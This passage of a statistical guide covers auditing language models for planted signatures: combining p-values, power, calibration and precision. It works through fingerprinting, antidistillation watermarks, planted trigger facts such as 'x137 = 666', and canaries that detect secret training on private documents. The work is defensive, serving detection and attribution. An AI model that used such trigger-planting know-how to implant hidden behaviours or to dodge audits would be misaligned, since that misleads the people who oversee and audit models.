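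The Cauchy and harmonic mean methods don't strictly guarantee the false positive rate when features depend on each other in an unknown way. In *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) calculate how much stricter each method's threshold must be to guarantee it. With 50 tests at the 0.01 level, the Cauchy and harmonic mean thresholds have to be about 6.6 times lower than for independent tests. For Fisher's method, expressed as a geometric mean of the p-values, the factor is about 70. For the minimum-p test, it is 1.005, because the Bonferroni correction already allows for any dependence.

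Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the auditor would have to multiply her harmonic mean by about 3.6, which gives 0.18. Bonferroni gives a smaller p-value, 0.077. It is the simplest of these methods, and also the best for her data if she wants a guarantee without shuffling.

Chen and colleagues also combined p-values for 3,170 genes from a breast cancer study, then removed the smallest p-values one at a time to see how long the combined result stayed significant. With thresholds for independent tests, the Cauchy result stayed significant until they had removed about 70 p-values, the harmonic mean about 110, and Fisher's method about 400. With thresholds that allow for any dependence, every method lost significance after they had removed one or two. The advantage of Fisher's method therefore depended on assuming that the tests were independent, which nobody could check from a single set of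 p-values.

### Running both tests

An auditor who does not know whether to expect a sparse or a dense signal might run both the minimum-p test and Fisher's method and report the smaller p-value. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but they do not always give false positives on the same data. So with five independent features and continuous p-values, at least one would give a false positive about 7% of the time. The rate grows if she also tries Stouffer's method, the Cauchy test and the harmonic mean.

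She can fix this by planning to run both tests and doubling the smaller p-value. This is a Bonferroni correction for two tests, so it is valid however closely the tests are related. On her data, the smaller p-value is Fisher's 0.0096, which doubles to 0.019.

| Method | Five of 0.06 | One of 0.002 and four of 0.5 | The auditor's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-p with Bonferroni | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
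| Fisher | 0.0017 | 0.055 | 0.0096 |
| Stouffer | 0.0003 | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| Cauchy | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Harmonic mean, uncorrected | 0.060 | 0.0098 | 0.051 |
| Smaller of minimum-p and Fisher, doubled | 0.0034 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

The doubled p-value is the only result in the table that is below 0.05 in all three columns. Stouffer's and Fisher's methods are each below 0.05 in two. Doubling gives a p-value at most twice that of the better of the two tests, while choosing the wrong test can inflate it far more. With five p-values of 0.06, for instance, the minimum-p result is more than 170 times Fisher's.

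Fang and colleagues use the Cauchy formula to combine the p-values from Fisher's method and its adaptive version. Applied to the auditor's 0.077 and 0.0096, the formula gives 0.017, slightly better than the 0.019 from doubling the smaller p-value. They also tried adding the minimum-p test as a third component. This helped when only one test carried a signal but greatly reduced power when many did, so an auditor should not include every available method just in case.

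An analyst who has good reason to expect one kind of signal should choose a single test, so that she doesn't have to double the smaller p-value to correct for running both. A document owner who planted five separate habits, each too weak to notice, could reasonably plan on Fisher's method. Someone searching a list of 200 features for a single verbal tic would do better with the minimum-p test.

Doubling the smaller p-value corrects only for the choice between the tests, so the auditor should still calculate Fisher's p-value by shuffling whole answers, which accounts for related features. She can also avoid doubling by recording the smaller of the two p-values after every shuffle and counting how often it is at least as small as the one she observed.

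## How many responses are needed and how far to trust a positive

With 20 answers in each group, Fisher's exact test detects a rise in emoji use from 10% to 40% only 62% of the time, and many signatures are weaker. The auditor should work out how many answers she needs before repeating her audit. If the new audit gives a positive, she also has to consider how often her procedure gives positives on models without a signature, and how common signatures are among the models she tests.

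### Choosing the number of answers

The number depends on the feature's usual rate p₁, the raised rate p₂ that she wants to be able to detect, her threshold, and the power she wants. A normal approximation gives the answers needed in each group:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value z_α is the one a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the significance threshold, so it is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 0.05. The value z_β is defined the same way for the chance of missing the signature, and is 0.842 when that chance is 20%, or 80% power. The observed difference is significant if it is at least z_α standard errors above zero. If the true difference is z_β standard errors above that cut-off, the observed difference will exceed the cut-off 80% of the time.

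Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires n = 155 responses per group, since (1.645 + 0.842)² is 6.18, the bracketed term is 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01. The table gives the number of responses needed per group in other cases, all with 80% power.

| Rise to detect | One test at 0.05 | Bonferroni for 5 tests | Bonferroni for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 47 | 76 | 100 |
| 10% to 20% | 155 | 251 | 333 |
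| 10% to 15% | 538 | 874 | 1,159 |
| 40% to 50% | 303 | 492 | 653 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,824 | 2,961 | 3,928 |

Fisher's exact test needs somewhat more answers because it is conservative. For a rise from 10% to 20%, a standard correction to the formula gives about 175 answers per group instead of 155, and about 360 instead of 333.

The number of answers needed depends more on the size of the difference than on how many features are tested. Halving the difference from ten points to five multiplies the number of answers by about 3.5. Correcting for 20 tests instead of one only doubles it, and correcting for 1,000 tests would take 560 answers per group.

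If trigger answers cost more than control answers, the auditor can collect fewer of them and more controls. With four control answers for every trigger answer, she needs 113 trigger answers instead of 155. All these figures are for independent answers, so if she sends each prompt several times, she has to multiply the figures by the design effect.

The hardest part is choosing p₂. In the auditor's data, 45% of trigger answers and 10% of control answers contained an emoji. If she assumed these were the true rates, she would plan on about 25 answers per group for Fisher's test on the emoji alone. But she noticed the emoji because it had the largest gap, so the true gap is probably smaller. If the true trigger rate is 25%, she would miss the signature more than half the time with 25 answers per group, and would need about 90. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter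 to her.

No simple formula gives the power of Fisher's method when features are correlated, but the auditor can estimate it by simulating the audit. She draws artificial control answers from her real ones, keeping each answer's five scores together, and makes artificial trigger answers by adding features at the rates she wants to detect. She then runs her planned test on these answers and repeats the process 1,000 times. The share of positives estimates the power to within about three percentage points.

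A signature that affects every word gives many observations per answer. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models to favour a secret, changing set of "green" tokens, but only in one kind of text, such as French. To test a suspect model, the owner pools its replies to many French prompts and checks whether the share of green tokens is higher than chance would explain. Suppose 25% of tokens would be green by chance and the fingerprint raises this to 26%. Detecting the rise with 80% power takes about 11,700 tokens, or 59 replies of 200 tokens each. Gloaguen and colleagues found that 1,000 queries were enough to detect the fingerprint even after the model was retrained or compressed.

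### Calibrating on models without the signature

A threshold of 0.05 gives a 5% false-positive rate only if the assumptions behind the test hold. The auditor can check them together by running her whole procedure, from prompts to final verdict, on models she knows lack the signature. If she does this 100 times and the true rate is 5%, she will nearly always see between one and ten false alarms. Many more would mean something is wrong, such as correlated features or a judge model that favours one group.

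If a test gives no false alarms in 100 independent trials, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 3%. A test with a true rate of 3% would still give no false alarms with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate after n independent trials without a false alarm is 3/n.

| False-positive rate she wants to rule out | Trials needed, all without a false alarm |
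|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic applies to perfect detection rates. Gloaguen and colleagues ran their detector five times on each model, and it succeeded every time on the three fingerprinted models in their main comparison. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The detector also found nothing in five runs on each original model, but that result alone would allow a false-positive rate of up to 45%. The theory behind the token test is a stronger reason to expect few false positives.

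Some scores don't follow a standard distribution, so their threshold has to be set by calibration. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) marks text by adjusting a model's internal activations as it writes, so that it uses certain grammatical constructions, such as the passive voice, more often. The detector computes z-scores for many such features, drops every score below 0.5, and combines the rest with Stouffer's method. Dropping the low scores removes all the evidence against a mark, so with ten independent features, the combined score of an unmarked text would average nearly 2 instead of 0.

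Harel-Canada and Sahai correct for this by scoring 100 unmarked texts and measuring how far a new text's score is above their average. They flag a text if its score is at least two standard deviations above that average, which gives a false-positive rate of about 2.3% if the scores follow a normal distribution. Only two or three of the 100 texts should exceed that threshold, too few to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 5%. The 2.3% therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

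The control models used for calibration should resemble the suspect model in everything except the signature, and the auditor needs several of them to estimate how often a model without the signature would test positive.

### A p-value from a secret key

In some designs, the p-value doesn't depend on other models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The teacher's owner chooses a secret key. At each step, the key and the last two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is labelled "green", and the teacher favours green tokens. A student trained on the teacher's answers picks up a faint version of this preference.

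To test a suspect model, the owner gives it n texts, no two ending in the same two tokens, and calculates g, the average probability that the model's next token is green. If the owner can't see the model's probabilities, they sample one next token for each text and count the green ones.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect's output does not depend on the key. Each of the n values is then an independent number between 0 and 1 with an average of one half, because the owner chose the key at random. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the mean of such numbers is likely to stray, which gives the p-value

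p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

when g is above one half. With 10,000 texts and g = 0.51, this is e^(−2), or 0.135. With g = 0.52, it is 0.0003.

Hoeffding's formula is conservative. For sampled tokens, a normal approximation would give 0.023 in the first case. With g = 0.51, the owner needs about 15,000 texts to reach a p-value of 0.05 with Hoeffding's formula and about 6,800 with the normal approximation. But Hoeffding's formula is valid for any number of texts. Its validity comes from the random choice of key, just as Fisher's exact test can rely on the random assignment of the trigger phrase. An owner who tests several keys has to correct for multiple testing.

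Xu and colleagues checked the formula on 100 runs with students trained on unmarked answers. At every threshold, the share of runs with a p-value below it was no larger than the threshold. They do not make clear whether they trained a new student for each run. If they reused students, the check covers fewer than 100 models.

The researchers also ran 100 trials with marked answers. In the most realistic setting, the owner sees only the student's text, doesn't have the student's training data, and designed the fingerprint with a different model. In this setting, the method detected 55% of the marked students at a false-positive rate of 0%, compared with 24% for an older way of favouring green tokens. The gap is too large to be chance. The 0% is less impressive, because for any set of 100 unmarked results, a threshold just below the smallest p-value gives no false positives. For new unmarked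 students, the false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%.

Stronger fingerprints are easier to detect but damage the teacher's answers more. In these trials, the teacher solved 67% of its maths problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Detection also became harder as Xu and colleagues mixed unmarked answers into the student's training data.

### What a hundred trials vary

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, plant a specific fact instead of a preference for certain words. A second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning and inserts the statement "x137 = 666" into 10% of the texts. The owner later prompts a suspect model with "x137 =" and checks the answers for "666". The table shows how often this test identified three students trained on the rewritten texts, and how often it gave a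 false alarm.

| Student model | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 queries | False alarms with 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 100 trials in which Ma and colleagues varied only the randomly sampled prompts, rather than training 100 students. The false-alarm figures therefore show how rarely three particular models give the planted answer by accident. An owner about to accuse a developer needs to know how often innocent models in general would test positive. Three models without a false alarm would, by themselves, be consistent with a rate of up to 63%.

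Few innocent models are likely to complete "x137 =" with "666", because the string is arbitrary. That arbitrariness, rather than the number of trials, is a good reason to trust the method. The reason is weaker for another mark that Ma and colleagues tried, where the model should answer "Yes" to the question "Are you distilled from watermarked outputs?" A model that tends to agree with its user might say yes without having trained on anything unusual, so an owner who used that mark would need to test many innocent models.

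Ma and colleagues also leave some doubt about which comparison models they used. They state their goal in terms of students trained on the teacher's original, unmarked answers, but attribute the measured false alarms to an undistilled model. A student of the unmarked teacher is the better control because it differs from the suspect only in the mark.

The paper doesn't specify how many of the 5 or 20 answers must contain the target. The results for Llama-3.2-3B roughly fit a rule that counts a single hit as a detection. If each query succeeds independently and five together succeed 55% of the time, 20 should succeed 96% of the time, close to the observed 99%. Under such a rule, each extra query adds another chance of a false alarm. The 2% false-alarm rate for Llama-3.1-8B with 20 queries would grow to about 18% with 200. An owner who wants to use more queries should fix the required number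 of hits in advance and raise it with the number of queries.

A detection rate is uninformative without the false-positive rate. Ma and colleagues tested an older method that replaces words with chosen synonyms. With five queries, it detected 94% to 99% of marked students, but it also flagged unmarked models in 76% to 80% of trials.

### Students that learn to ask a question

In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) planted a habit that resembles one of the auditor's five style features. They instructed a teacher model to end each answer with a question about the user's situation, then trained student models on its answers. They later questioned the students without any such instruction.

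The first experiment compared one marked student with one unmarked student, both built on Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base. A fixed rule checked whether each answer ended in a question mark. On 452 matched prompts, the marked student ended its answer with a question mark 450 times (95% interval 98.4% to 99.9%) and the unmarked student 23 times (95% interval 3.4% to 7.5%).

Even a very small p-value for these counts shows only that these two students differ. To test whether the training reliably passes on the habit, Yang and colleagues then trained 63 students, using three model families, seven training conditions and three random seeds for each combination. Each student answered the same 561 prompts, and a judge model scored the 35,343 answers.

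Four of the conditions used the teacher's answers to the original prompts. In the "strong" condition, the teacher had the instruction for every prompt. In the "soft" condition, it had the instruction for about 20% of them. In the "style" condition, it was instructed on the same 20% to include a piece of conditional advice, such as "In practice, this works best when...", with no question. The remaining condition was an unmarked baseline. (The other three conditions repeated the baseline, soft and strong training with paraphrased prompts.)

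| Student family | Strong | Soft | Baseline, question | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 80.9% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| OLMo | 73.6% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen | 41.1% | 16.0% | 1.7% | 7.4% |

The baseline rates for conditional advice were between about 1.5% and 1.8%.

At these rates, Fisher's exact test would need roughly 20 answers from one OLMo student and 20 from an unmarked counterpart to detect the soft habit with 80% power. The soft habit in a Qwen student would take roughly 60 per group, and the style habit about 200. An auditor outside the company would rarely have an unmarked counterpart and would have to rely on other controls.

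The unmarked Gemma students never asked such a question in 1,683 answers. Yang and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.23% for the true rate. Their calculation treats the answers as independent, although they come from three students that answered the same 561 prompts. The limit describes those three students well, but three are too few to show how much unmarked Gemma students can vary. Students trained in the same way can differ considerably. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased the prompts before collecting the teacher's answers, the three Gemma students in the strong condition showed the habit in 34%, 58% and 52% of their answers.

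Scoring becomes less reliable when the habit is rare. Yang and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on 200 answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For conditional advice, kappa was 0.78 on this sample, which contained more positive answers than usual. It fell to 0.40 after they adjusted for the true share of positives, 3.7%. When real cases are rare, a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of ordinary answers can produce a large part of the positives by mistake. The auditor should therefore check a judge on the same mix of answers it will score in the audit.

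### Detecting training on private documents

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen and colleagues look for a much fainter trace. The auditor uploads documents containing the rare marker, asks questions about them, and gives higher ratings to answers that contain a pattern such as a row of emojis. An honest provider may train on the questions, answers and ratings, but not on the documents. If a provider also trains on the documents, its model can learn to link the marker to the pattern.

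The test measures the log probability that the model would write the pattern at a certain point in its answer, rather than counting emojis. It does this with and without the marker in each document, then averages the difference over many documents. On one set of documents, the average difference for models trained with those documents was about 0.08, which means the marker made the pattern roughly 8% more likely.

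Counting would be impractical for an effect this small. If the pattern appeared in 10% of answers without the marker, an 8% relative increase would bring it to 10.8%, and detecting that would take about 16,600 answers per group. If it appeared in 1%, detecting the same relative increase would take about 184,000. The more sensitive measure works only if the provider reveals the model's probabilities, which not all do.

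For each of two sets of documents, Chen and colleagues report training 50 models that followed the rules and 50 that broke them. In each case, marked examples made up 1% of the training data. They set the threshold so that 10% of the compliant models exceeded it. On the first set, 67% of the violating models exceeded it, and on the second set 60% did. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violating model scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one, was 0.756 on the first set, where 0.5 is chance. The trace weakened when marked examples made up 0.5% of the training data and nearly disappeared at 0.1%.

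Chen and colleagues give the 67% a 90% interval of 33% to 77%, which is wide partly because only a handful of the highest-scoring compliant models determine the threshold. The number of models behind the 67% is also unclear. A share of 50 models has to be a multiple of 2%, so 67% cannot be one unless Chen and colleagues interpolated between results. The figure is close to 20 out of 30, and another comparison in the paper gives the same 67% with 30 models per condition.

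The 10% is equally uncertain, because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold to produce that rate among the models they had. With 50 compliant models, the rate for new models could plausibly be from about 3% to 20%.

### How many positives are real

The share of positives that are real, called the precision, depends on how common the signature is. If a test detects a share D of the models with a signature and falsely flags a share F of the others, and a share π of all the models tested have one, then

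precision = Dπ / (Dπ + F(1 − π))

Chen and colleagues report a precision of 87% for their first set of documents. This figure, 0.67/(0.67 + 0.10), assumes that half the models tested broke the rules, as in their experiment. They note that precision may be lower in practice, where violations are rarer.

Most positives can be false when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 providers train on private documents. The test would flag 67 of the 100 violators, but also 990 of the 9,900 honest providers. Only 67 of the 1,057 positives, or about 6%, would be real, so an accusation based on this test alone would probably be wrong.

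Even if the test detected every violator, its precision would rise only to 9%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more, as the table shows.

| Test | Precision if 50% have a signature | If 10% do | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 67%, 10% false positives | 87% | 43% | 6% |
| Detects 80%, 5% false positives | 94% | 64% | 14% |
| Detects 80%, 0.1% false positives | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

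For a single style feature, the stricter test in the last row needs only 2.5 times as many answers. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at a threshold of 0.001 takes 387 answers per group, instead of the 155 needed at the looser threshold. If only 1% of models have a signature, the stricter test raises the precision from 14% to 89%.

This works only if the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Checking that by calibration alone would take nearly 3,000 trials without a false positive. If the auditor assigned the trigger phrase at random and used Fisher's exact test, the test itself limits how often chance produces a false positive. She still has to rule out other explanations, such as a phrase whose ordinary meaning invites emojis, and these can easily be more common than one in 1,000.

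For the document test, collecting more answers from the same model may not help. Chen and colleagues already averaged over many documents, and much of the remaining variation probably comes from differences between training runs. If so, a compliant model that scored high by chance would score high again. It would be better to plant new markers and test the provider's next model. If the probability of a violation starts at 1%, one positive raises it to 6%, and a second, independent positive would raise it to about 31%.

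π is usually unknown, but the auditor can work out how large it must be for a positive to be more likely real than not. For the document test, at least 13% of comparable providers would have to break the rules. An auditor who already has other evidence against a particular provider may reasonably start with a higher probability than that, but one who screens hundreds of models without prior suspicion probably should not, and would do better to treat each positive as a reason for a further test.

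### What to report

A sentence such as "the model used significantly more emojis (p = 0.0155)" leaves out most of what a reader needs. The auditor should list every feature she scored and give the counts for both groups, so that a reader can repeat each test.

She should also report the size of each difference with a confidence interval. The table uses Newcombe's method, which combines the uncertainty in the two rates.

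| Style feature | Trigger answers (of 20) | Control answers (of 20) | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 9 | 2 | 35 | 7 to 57 |
| Closing question | 8 | 3 | 25 | −3 to 48 |
| Numbered list | 10 | 5 | 25 | −5 to 49 |
| Semicolon | 6 | 2 | 20 | −5 to 43 |
| Closing summary phrase | 5 | 5 | 0 | −26 to 26 |

With only 40 answers, the intervals are wide. The phrase might raise the emoji rate by 7 points or by 57, and the data for the summary phrase are compatible with a large change in either direction. These intervals treat each feature separately. A Bonferroni correction for five features calls for 99% intervals, and the one for the emoji runs from −2 to 62, which includes zero and is consistent with the corrected p-value of 0.077.

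Her report should lead with the test she planned, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.077, so she reports no signature. She can add the p-value of 0.0096 from Fisher's method if she says that she had not planned that test and that its formula assumes independent features. Readers may reasonably take the second result as a reason to run a larger audit.

She should say how many answers she excluded and why. In their first experiment, Yang and colleagues began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 452 that both students finished answering within the length limit. The limit cut off 525 of the unmarked student's answers but only 222 of the marked student's. Without the exclusion, the unmarked student would have seemed to ask fewer questions because more of its answers were cut off. The exclusion also means that the results apply mainly to prompts with fairly short answers.

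The tester should report the number of false alarms and trials in the calibration, such as "0 of 100, so the rate is probably below 3%", and say whether the trials used different models or only different prompts. If she ran no calibration, she should say so and state which assumptions the p-value depends on. If she claims that a positive is probably real, she also has to state how common she assumed signatures to be, because a reader who assumes 1% instead of 50% may reach the opposite conclusion from the same result.
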